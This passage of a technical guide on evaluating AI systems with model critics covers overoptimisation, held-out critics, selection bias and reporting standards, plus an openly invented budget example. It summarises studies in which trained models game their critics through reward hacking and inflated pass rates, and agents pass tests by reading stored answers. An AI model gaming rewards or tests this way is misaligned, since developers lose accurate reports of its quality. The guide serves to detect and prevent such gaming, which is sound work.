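
During the notice period before the old critic is shut down, the evaluator can have it score the current system's answers and re-score some earlier ones to measure its noise. An open-weight critic avoids this deadline, which is one reason *PersistBench* (2026), a test of models' long-term memory, favoured critics that people can host themselves.

After the shutdown, the options depend on what the evaluator saved.

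| What remains | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|
| Old answers with their old scores | Have the new critic score the same answers, then compare the two sets item by item |
| Old answers without scores | Re-score them and start a new series |
| Old scores, with human labels for some of the same answers | Estimate the old critic's errors and correct its reported averages |
| Old scores only | Keep the old chart, and compare only the systems on it |

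The first option recovers most of the overlap between the old and new critics' scores without calling the old critic again. When Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, Sonnet 4 had already scored all the Portuguese essays, so they could still be used to compare it with Sonnet 4.5. It had not scored the English essays, and those scores could no longer be obtained.

A comparison based on old answers includes none from newer systems, so a score conversion fitted to it may be wrong for them. It also can't distinguish a real change in ranking from noise in the old critic's scores unless someone saved repeat runs of that critic. If only the old scores remain, the evaluator could run the old system again and have the new critic score its new answers. This would allow comparison with other systems scored by the new critic, but it wouldn't show how the two critics' scores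 relate, because they would have judged different answers.

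## Keeping one critic out of optimisation

When people or programs use a critic's scores to decide what to keep, the answers change to suit the critic, including its mistakes. The scores can then stop measuring quality even though the critic hasn't changed. The usual safeguard against this overoptimisation is to use one critic's scores to guide the work (the training critic) and keep a second critic's scores out of those decisions (the held-out critic). If only the training critic's scores improve, the answers may not be any better.

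### How overoptimisation happens

Suppose a developer trains the refund agent to raise its score from a critic, and the critic scores replies that sound thorough slightly too high.

1. At first, most changes that raise the score also help customers, such as giving the date by which the money should arrive. Score and quality rise together.
2. Real improvements become harder to find. Sounding thorough is still easy, so it accounts for more and more of the increase in score.
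3. Eventually the agent adds material that makes its replies worse, because the critic still rewards it. The score keeps rising while quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores the large model gave the answers rose and then fell.

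Language models that score with rubrics show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training critic. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the model on a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Claude's greater strictness can't explain these declines, because constant strictness would lower its scores throughout training rather than make them fall partway through.

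The same researchers reduced the decline by leaving a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, but the science score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.

It is hard to predict when the two scores will diverge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases by adding a bonus to the critic's score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. In six of their eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers early in training. A held-out check at step 60 would have missed all six cases, so checks have to continue for as long as training does.

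### Every choice that uses the score

Any procedure that uses a critic's scores to choose between alternatives optimises against that critic. The most obvious example is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

| Form of optimisation | What the critic's scores decide |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Which behaviour training makes more likely |
| Preference training | Which of two answers the model learns to prefer |
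| Prompt search | Which instructions survive to the next round |
| Best-of-n selection | Which of n answers the user receives |
| Checkpoint choice | Which saved copy of a model the developer releases |
| Manual revision | Which changes a developer keeps after reading the scores |

Best-of-n selection can inflate a critic's scores without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then act as the critic of its own programs. Of programs picked at random, the critic accepted about 47%, and 27% passed hidden tests. Of the programs the critic rated highest for each problem, it accepted about 88%, but only 29% passed. With 16 programs to choose from, the critic usually accepted at least one, whether or not it worked.

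Selection can also fail because the scores contain too little information. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted images of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times. The critic often gave several versions the same score. When ties went to the earliest version, choosing by score changed accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) by −0.006 on one dataset and +0.007 on the other, compared with keeping the first version. Always choosing the most accurate version would have gained 0.019 and 0.026, respectively. Kim also cites a best-of-n study in which the critic's choices achieved only 21% of the available improvement.

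Prompt search can also exploit the software around a critic. Wahi describes agents that passed 100% of their tests when their true pass rate was 68%, because they could read stored answers in their working environment. A second critic reading the same outputs could easily have missed this, so held-out questions and their answers must be stored where the system can't reach them.

### A training critic against a three-family panel

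Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong training critic with a panel that took no part in training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training critic and another used GPT-OSS-120B. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

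Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel and the training critics judged the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from how they applied the rubrics.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training critic credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

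exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

over all criteria for 300 test questions. The weight of a criterion is w. N is 1 if the training critic has newly credited it and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training critic newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If the whole panel rejects only the 3-point criterion, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

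| Field | Training critic | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the first run, almost two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to a small generator.

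The exploitation rate can rise even if the generator has not learned to exploit anything. A critic that makes random mistakes will always mark some unmet criteria as met, and these mistakes make up a larger share of newly credited criteria once real improvements are rare. The panel's scores are better evidence of quality. In the medicine run with the weak critic, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end or very close to it, so they gave no reason to stop training.

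The researchers also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the critic.

| Training step | Score after training with GPT-4o-mini | Score after training with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak critic, the model lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, although the paper puts the loss at a quarter. It still finished well above its starting point. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the decline varies between runs.

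With the strong critic, exploitation did not grow over time, but it never disappeared. Some of the measured exploitation may reflect the panel's own mistakes. When the researchers compared the critics' verdicts with those of medical experts on a separate set of answers, the strong critic, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. The panel was clearly more accurate than the weak critic, but not clearly more accurate than the strong one.

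Both training critics made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini, the weaker critic, made about seven times as many. Of these mistakes, 36% were giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, 35% were crediting something the answer hadn't said, and 29% were accepting a loose match to what the criterion required.

### When both critics use the same rubric

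An independent critic can catch mistakes in applying a rubric, but not omissions from the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original medical model with the one trained under the strong critic. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

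| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria on errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. These changes happened together, but the study doesn't establish that the rubrics' balance caused them.

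The comparison without rubrics was also biased, because its prompt asked about conciseness and told the critics to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer. Doctors or patients might have minded the length less, but no human raters compared these answers. On the HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

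A held-out critic should therefore be a different model and work from different instructions. For the refund agent, the training critic could use the detailed rubric, while the held-out critic judges more broadly whether the reply solves the customer's problem. If the two disagree about which version is better, people should read a sample of the replies before anyone changes the rubric.

A held-out critic with its own instructions can still miss the damage if it tests the wrong task. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the model with a planted bias scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a model trained without the bias scored 33.3. But the biased model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, which uses a model critic to judge responses to general requests.

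### When the held-out critic has the same blind spot

Giving critics different instructions helps little if they all accept the same wrong answers. In his main experiment, Zhou had Qwen3 4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. He measured accuracy against an answer key that he kept out of both the judging and the training. He calls this key a hidden anchor, but it is unrelated to the anchor sets used to detect changes in a critic.

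During training, the critic's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other critics, including some from different model families, also accepted the model's errors more often. The table comes from one of three training runs.

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training critic) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
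| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even when a panel accepted an answer only if all three families agreed, it passed 55% of the wrong answers. The average over the three runs was 65%.

Training against this panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three critics accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3 14B was not used in that training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%. If it had been the held-out critic, its scores would have wrongly indicated that the generator had improved. It belonged to the generator's family, so a less closely related critic might have done better. Llama's acceptance rate also rose in the main experiment, though less than any other critic's.

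In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the critic accepted. The gap between the critic's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflated scores therefore came from training on the critic's verdicts, not from preference training in general.

The size of the possible damage depends on how often the generator is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

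The critic can overestimate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which is 80 points when accuracy is 20% but only 10 when it is 90%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the generator from reasoning at length. When the generator could reason normally, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the overestimate was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where accuracy was 89%, the critic slightly underestimated accuracy. The main experiment therefore shows a risk when problems are too hard for the generator, but doesn't estimate how large the error usually is.

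Training doesn't always exploit the critic's blind spot, even when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and critic. The critic's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two, so a single run without a rise is weak evidence that a critic is safe to optimise against.

### Why committing to an answer first helps

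Qwen3 4B could solve 93% of these problems itself, so lack of ability didn't explain why it accepted so many wrong answers. Telling it to solve each problem before scoring and to reject doubtful answers left its false acceptance rate at 0.719. When Zhou then required it to write down its own answer first and accept only answers that matched, the rate fell to 0.012.

Suppose the correct answer is 18 and the generator's answer is 24. A critic that reads the generator's working first may find each step plausible and accept 24. A critic that has already written 18 will see that the answers differ. To accept 24, it would have to reach the same wrong answer on its own. If it forms its answer independently, then

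false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − critic's own accuracy

which is about 0.07 here. A rate of 0.719 is ten times that limit, so the critic can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou concludes that the answer it was reading had influenced it, an effect known as anchoring. The generator's answer was still visible in the commit-first test, so hiding it wasn't necessary.

The experiment may not completely isolate anchoring. The commit-first version also changed the rule for accepting an answer, and the standard critic's replies were limited to 256 tokens in a fixed format, which left little room to work through the problem. The test used only 128 problems, so a rate of 0.012 corresponds to about one wrong answer. But on all 1,319 test problems, a critic that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer also had a false acceptance rate of about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of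 correct answers. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar improvement in 2023 when GPT-4 solved mathematics problems before judging answers to them.

The independent solution also prevented false gains when used as a training reward. In three runs, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the generator's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The method depends on a critic that can solve the task. When Zhou applied it to best-of-16 selection on the programming problems, the gap between the critic's pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3 8B. For Qwen3 1.7B, which usually wrote wrong solutions, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

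The method also needs a correct answer to compare with the agent's reply. A critic can look up the correct refund date before reading the reply, but there is no single correct way to apologise. For an apology, the critic could first list the points a good reply should contain, but Zhou leaves such open-ended uses to future work.

### Gains that survived other critics

Optimising against a critic can produce real improvements. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the held-out scores rose considerably before they levelled off or fell.

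To search for better prompts, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, generated many prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B compare the resulting answers in pairs. They then tested the winning prompts on 16 reasoning tasks, using answer keys that the critic had not seen. On 13 of the tasks, their method had the highest accuracy of the five methods compared. On one of those 13, accuracy rose from 76.6% without a special prompt to 94.2%.

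For open-ended questions, they took ten prompts from their method and ten from a rival method, and had critics from other model families re-score the stored answers. On a five-point scale, their prompts scored higher by 0.18 points with Llama, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This second test covered only one type of question, and the critics could see reference answers, which made judging easier. Both methods had also used Llama's verdicts to choose prompts, so the test shows that one method kept its lead over the other but doesn't measure how much either had improved on an ordinary prompt. In a small check, ten people compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods differently. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher.

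The critic's accuracy on the task seems to matter. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct answer 89% of the time on one task but only 59% on a geometry task. The geometry prompt it chose was 11.4 points less accurate than the one the researchers would have chosen with labelled answers. Prompt search may also be safer because it tries far fewer alternatives than reinforcement learning, but this study didn't compare the two.

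### How selection uses up a held-out critic

A held-out critic stops being held out when its scores influence a choice. Suppose a team has 20 equally good versions of the refund agent, and the held-out critic scores each with a standard error of 2 points. Some scores will be too high by chance. On average, the highest of 20 independent scores is 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version will seem to have gained

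1.87 × 2 = 3.7 points

although it is no better than the others. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of versions. Its last column shows how far the winner must be ahead of a precisely measured baseline to keep the chance of a false claim at 5%.

| Equal versions compared | Average apparent gain | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 3.9 points |
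| 5 | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |

These figures assume that the errors are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are often very similar, so 20 of them may behave like fewer than 20 independent versions. If all versions answer the same questions, any error they share cancels out when they are compared, and the standard error should cover only the error that differs between them.

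Selection exaggerates real differences too. If the versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement error is still 2, the winner of 20 will appear to be 4.2 points above average, on average, but will really be only 0.8 points above it. This is because true quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores (1² out of 1² + 2²).

Scoring the winner again on new questions removes the part of the gain that came from lucky questions, but not the part that came from the critic's bias. Suppose the 2-point errors arise because the critic consistently overrates some versions' style. It will overrate the same style on new questions, and the apparent gain of 3.7 points will remain. Detecting this bias takes another critic or people. Optimisation can therefore make either the questions or the critic unreliable as a test without affecting the other, so a team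 needs to keep track of how it has used both.

The same applies to a critic that monitors training. In the rubric dropout study, Claude scored a checkpoint every 20 steps. A developer who released the step-240 checkpoint because Claude scored it highest would need fresh questions and a different critic to estimate its quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to choose a checkpoint without consulting a held-out critic. They put the rubric in the generator's prompt, let it write answers, and calculate

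average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)]

per token, using the generator's own probabilities. The result is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the generator learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97. It can't reveal gaps in the rubric, because it measures only how well the generator has absorbed it.

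### The reusable holdout

Statisticians faced this problem before model critics existed, because analysts often test one idea after another on the same held-out data. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each query, the program compares the results on the training data and the held-out data.

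- If the two are close, it returns the training result, which tells the analyst very little about the held-out data.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out its exact value. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

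A team can adapt this idea to critics. Suppose the threshold is 3 points and a new version of the refund agent gains 6 points on the training critic's scores. If it gains 5 on the held-out critic's scores, the program reports only that the critics agree. If it gains 1, the program reports a gain of roughly 1 point and deducts one from the budget. The program compares gains instead of raw scores so that a difference in strictness between the critics doesn't use up the budget.

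The mathematical guarantee only partly applies to a critic. It protects against overfitting to chance features of the held-out data, assuming that both sets come from the same source, but not against a preference that the critic would show on any set of questions. The method is still a sensible way to limit what developers learn, but the budget is a matter of judgment.

### Rules for access, query limits and retirement

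The following rules keep the held-out critic's scores from steering the work, or at least make it clear when they have.

1. Before the test, write down which version the critic will score, which questions it will use and how large a lead will count as an improvement.
2. Give one person or program access to the held-out critic. Developers, and any software that proposes changes, should not see its explanations or its verdicts on single answers. An explanation reveals much more than a total score about what the critic rewards.
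3. Use separate critics for monitoring and for the final test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, use a similar arrangement for an agent that builds difficult tests for other models. A cheap outside model attempts each draft, an expensive one attempts only the selected draft, and the agent sees neither result. People who watch the cheap model's results could still act on them, so the expensive model provides the cleaner test.
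4. Set a limit on the number of versions before starting. With a standard error of 2 points, a team that wants to detect a 5-point lead should compare no more than eight. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error and reduce the lead needed with 20 versions from 5.6 points to 2.8.
5. Count every result that changes someone's decision, including a warning. Wahi's system warns of overfitting when the training pass rate rises but the held-out pass rate doesn't. This is a useful alarm, but a team that revises its prompt after each warning is optimising against the held-out cases.
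6. Report how many versions the critic scored, including the rejected ones. Readers can't judge a 4-point lead without knowing whether it was the best of two or the best of 100.

The team should retire the held-out questions when it reaches the limit or when the questions leak to the developers. It should retire the critic when the critic's scores have repeatedly guided choices, or when its answers or verdicts have entered the generator's training data. In those cases, retiring only the questions is not enough, because the generator may have adapted to what the critic scores highly.

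A retired critic can still serve as a training critic. Its replacement should score the stored outputs of earlier versions of the generator, so the team can check past improvements with a critic that had no influence on them. If the team can't find a critic that is both unrelated and accurate enough, the final test should use human labels or, for tasks such as programming, automated tests never shown to the generator.

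## Running all five practices on a limited budget

The five practices draw on the same few model families and human labels, so a team with a limited budget can't apply all of them in full. The example below, including its results, is invented. A company wants a better prompt for its refund assistant. It can use models from three unrelated families, called Alder, Birch and Cedar, and can afford 400 human labels. For each label, two people judge which of two replies to the same question is better, or whether they tie. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgment at $5 and a critic call at $0.01 or less. At those prices, the 800 judgments cost $4,000, enough for at least 400,000 critic calls.

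### Assigning the families

The assistant already runs on an Alder model, so Alder is the generator. Birch is the training critic, whose verdicts are used to choose among candidate prompts, and Cedar is the held-out critic.

On the first 100 labelled pairs, the critics' verdicts correlate with the human verdicts at 0.72 for Alder, 0.65 for Birch and 0.60 for Cedar. Birch's lead over Cedar could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06. Still, the better critic should do the training, because a search exploits the training critic's errors, while human labels can correct the held-out critic's. The choice can matter a lot, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they compared candidate training critics on medical answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of all criteria, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

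### Dividing the labels

| Purpose | Pairs | Source | When people label them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the critics' prompts | 100 | Early drafts, with some difficult cases added | Before the search |
| Anchors | 50 | The same | Before the search |
| Validation | 250 | Random sample of the final test | After the search |

The team has to set aside part of its labeling budget for validation, because the replies to be labeled don't exist until the search has produced a new prompt. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a similar division for panels of critics, with separate labels for proposing panels, fitting the rule that combines the critics' votes, and choosing the final panel. Comparing more panels requires more labels for the last step. Using single critics avoids most of this extra labeling.

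According to *Causal Judge Evaluation*, spending is balanced between labels and critic calls when the labels' share of the cost equals their share of the uncertainty. In the paper's experiment, 5% of 1,000 prompts had labels, and the shortage of labels caused about 90% of the uncertainty. Labelling about 17% would have been best. In the refund assistant's final test, the validation labels account for 98% of the cost and 95% of the uncertainty, so the balance is about right.

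### The order of steps

1. Write down the decision rule. The team will ship the new prompt if the whole 95% interval for its win rate is above 50%, with ties counting as half, and if the share of correct refund dates doesn't fall. A program checks the dates against payment records.
2. Check the critics' lineage, pin their versions, and remove version names from the replies.
3. Label 150 pairs and split them at random into tuning pairs and anchors. Tune the critics' prompts for at most five drafts, then freeze them and score the anchors.
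4. Let Birch compare 20 candidate prompts with the current one, then freeze the winner.
5. Generate replies to 2,000 new questions with the old and new prompts. Re-score the anchors to check that neither critic has changed.
6. Let Cedar judge the new pairs. If it finds no gain, stop and save the validation labels. This counts as one use of the held-out critic.
7. Have people label 250 random pairs without seeing the critics' verdicts, then combine the results and decide.

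Step 3 resembles the pilot stage that Chehbouni and colleagues recommend, in which a team tests its critic on a small mix of random and difficult cases before paying for the full evaluation. They also ask teams to report their tuning results and stopping rule.

The team judges every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

| Task | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning three critics | 100 pairs × 2 orders × 5 drafts × 3 critics | 3,000 |
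| Anchors, before and after the search | 50 pairs × 2 orders × 5 runs × 2 critics × 2 occasions | 2,000 |
| Prompt search with Birch | 20 prompts × 300 questions × 2 orders | 12,000 |
| Final test with Birch and Cedar | 2,000 pairs × 2 orders × 2 critics | 8,000 |
| Repeat runs with Cedar | 200 pairs × 2 orders × 4 extra runs | 1,600 |
| Total | | 26,600 |

These calls cost at most $266. Ayyagari recommends five runs for leaderboards but acknowledges that this is expensive in prompt tuning. Here, it would add 48,000 calls to the search. The team instead repeats 200 of the final pairs, enough to estimate Cedar's flip rate.

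### From scores to a decision

The new prompt's apparent advantage shrinks with each check.

| Who judged | Questions | New prompt's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 300 used in the search | 71% |
| Birch | 2,000 new ones | 67% |
| Cedar | The same 2,000 | 62% |
| People | 250 of the 2,000 | 55% |

Luck could explain the first drop. Birch's scores in the search have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts would appear 4.7 points better than it is. The second drop suggests that the new prompt suits Birch's tastes in ways that Cedar doesn't share. The third shows that Cedar also overrates the new prompt, as the counts for the 250 labelled pairs confirm:

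| | Cedar: new reply better | Cedar: tie or order-dependent | Cedar: old reply better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: new reply better | 87 | 15 | 8 |
| People: tie | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| People: old reply better | 17 | 16 | 52 |

Cedar's verdicts match people's on 63% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.42. Where they choose opposite winners, Cedar picks the new reply on 17 pairs and the old one on eight. Cedar may favor the new replies because they are 20% longer. People judged a random sample of the same replies, so their labels can correct Cedar's average bias whatever its cause.

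Cedar's win rate for the new prompt is 61.2% on the labelled pairs and 62.0% on the other 1,750. PPI++, the correction that adjusts how much the result relies on the critic, gives

55.0 + 0.51 × (62.0 − 61.2) = 55.4%

with a margin of 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 50.8% to 60.0%. The human labels alone would give 49.6% to 60.4%, which fails the rule. Cedar's uncorrected scores would give 60.0% to 63.8%, an interval that is too high and too narrow.

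The critics' anchor scores have moved no more than they do between repeat runs, and the share of correct refund dates has risen from 96.5% to 96.9%. The team ships the new prompt and reports a win rate of 55%, not 71%. The true gain could be very small, so the team would have needed a stricter rule for a change that was hard to reverse.

### What each choice cost

**Panel or held-out critic.** Training with a panel of Birch and Cedar would have halved the influence of any bias that only Birch has, but it would have left no unrelated critic for the final test. The team keeps Cedar for that test and accepts that the search will follow Birch's biases. Well-equipped researchers also run short of unrelated critics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained against OpenAI models, and their three-member reference panel included another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4.

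With 250 random labels, the team could correct the average bias of any critic, including Birch. Cedar's main advantage is that it can give a warning before the team uses those labels. Its verdicts on the final test cost $40, compared with $2,500 for the human ones.

Alder agreed with people most often, but it is related to the generator. The team excludes it because a search guided by Alder could favor traits that Alder models rate highly in their own writing. In the final test, Cedar's correlation was 0.57 and the margin was 4.6 points. A critic with a correlation of 0.70 would have narrowed the margin to 4.1 points. A team with enough random labels could reasonably accept a related critic for the final test, but not for the search.

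The 100 pairs used to tune the critics' prompts can't also validate those critics. Suppose Cedar's correlation would have been 0.45 without tuning. Adding the 100 tuning labels to the validation set would then have given the untuned critic a margin of 4.2 points, narrower than the tuned critic's 4.6. Tuning would have had to raise the correlation to 0.68 to match that margin in the final test. The main reason to tune is therefore to improve Birch for the search, which can lead to a better prompt. Moving another 100 labels from validation to tuning would probably have widened the margin to 5.9 points, too wide for the team to ship.

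The team keeps the same version of Cedar until the decision, even if a better one appears. If the provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire that version, the team can either run the compatibility test on the 50 anchors, which takes 400 calls, or re-score all 2,000 stored pairs, which takes 4,000. Using the 50 anchors as validation labels instead would have reduced the margin to 4.2 points. Fifty anchors are also too few to reliably detect small changes in a critic.

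### A minimum version for a small team

A small team can manage with one critic model and 100 human labels to check it against. The critic should stay at a fixed version and come from a model family unrelated to the assistant's. The team uses an existing critic prompt, hides version names and has the critic judge every pair in both orders. If developers revise the assistant's prompt while watching the critic's scores, the critic is no longer held out, so people have to do the held-out evaluation.

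The team should therefore use all 100 labels on a random sample of the final replies. One person can label them all and a second can label 30, which is enough to reveal serious disagreement. The labelling costs $650, and judging 500 pairs with the critic costs another $10. With an untuned critic like the one above, the margin is about 8 points, so the team can confirm only a win rate of roughly 58% or more. After the decision, the labelled pairs can serve as tuning items or anchors for the next release.

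### What a report must disclose

| What to report | What to infer if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The critic's exact version, settings and dates of use | Nobody can repeat the evaluation, and scores from different dates may come from different critics. |
| Known links between the critic and each system, including training data | A lead for the critic's relatives may be favouritism. |
| The full prompt, the rule for ties and the share of replies the parser could read | Unreadable replies may have counted as verdicts. |
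| Whether the critic judged both orders, and its flip rate | Order may have decided a close result. |
| What the evaluator hid, and the average length of each system's answers | Names or length may explain part of the lead. |
| The number of human labels for each system, who gave them and how they chose the items | The critic's accuracy on these answers is unknown. |
| Counts of agreement and disagreement for each system | High agreement may hide missed failures or a bias towards one system. |
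| Which labels tuned the critic, and when tuning stopped | The reported agreement may be too high. |
| How many versions the team compared, and which critic chose the winner | The winner's lead may be luck or overoptimisation. |
| The winner's result with a held-out critic or people | The gain may exist only in the training critic's scores. |
| Anchor scores, and re-scored old outputs, for any comparison over time | The critic may have changed instead of the system. |
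| The correlation between errors, for a panel | Unanimous verdicts may be little better than one critic's. |
| An interval that includes uncertainty from the human labels | The real uncertainty is larger than the printed interval suggests. |

An omission doesn't prove that a team skipped the check, but readers can't give credit for a check they can't see.

### Published proposals and actual reports

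Several proposals cover parts of this table. The broadest, by Chehbouni and colleagues, has 45 questions and also covers the purpose of the evaluation, the values behind its criteria and the harm a wrong result could do. Yang and colleagues pair each item with the failure it prevents, such as a parser artefact that looks like a change in accuracy. Ayyagari asks researchers to report the score from every run so that others can calculate their own intervals. Martinez's survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), gives six rules for studies of how websites get cited in AI search answers, and notes that the field's founding paper used a critic from the same model family as the generator.

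The next table shows what each proposal explicitly asks for.

| Proposal | Unrelated critic | Human labels | Critic's version | Held-out critic | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ayyagari | Two families, related or not | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Order and length |
| Martinez | Yes | Yes | No | A measure that needs no critic | Order and source |

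None asks for a held-out critic, perhaps because most of these proposals address one-off evaluations more than repeated optimisation.

Studies often omit even a basic comparison between the model critic and human judgments. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to classify 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of the 679 that used a model critic, 254 (37%) compared it with human judgments. Another 179 had both model and human judgments but reported no comparison, although about three-quarters of them used at least one of the same criteria for both. In many of those studies, the comparison would probably have needed little extra labelling.

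Tests for bias are even rarer in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found no such tests in 36 of 49 studies. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) lists 33 papers, ten of which did not compare the critic's judgments with human or other trusted labels. One of the ten used a critic to judge Arabic answers and relied on GPT-4's 85% agreement with people in English.

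Some 2026 papers report much more. *SciIntBench*, which tests whether models help with research misconduct, reports the share of readable verdicts and the agreement between its two critics. Three people also labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the request. Reporting the results separately for each phrasing showed that agreement was lowest for covert requests, which an overall figure would have hidden.

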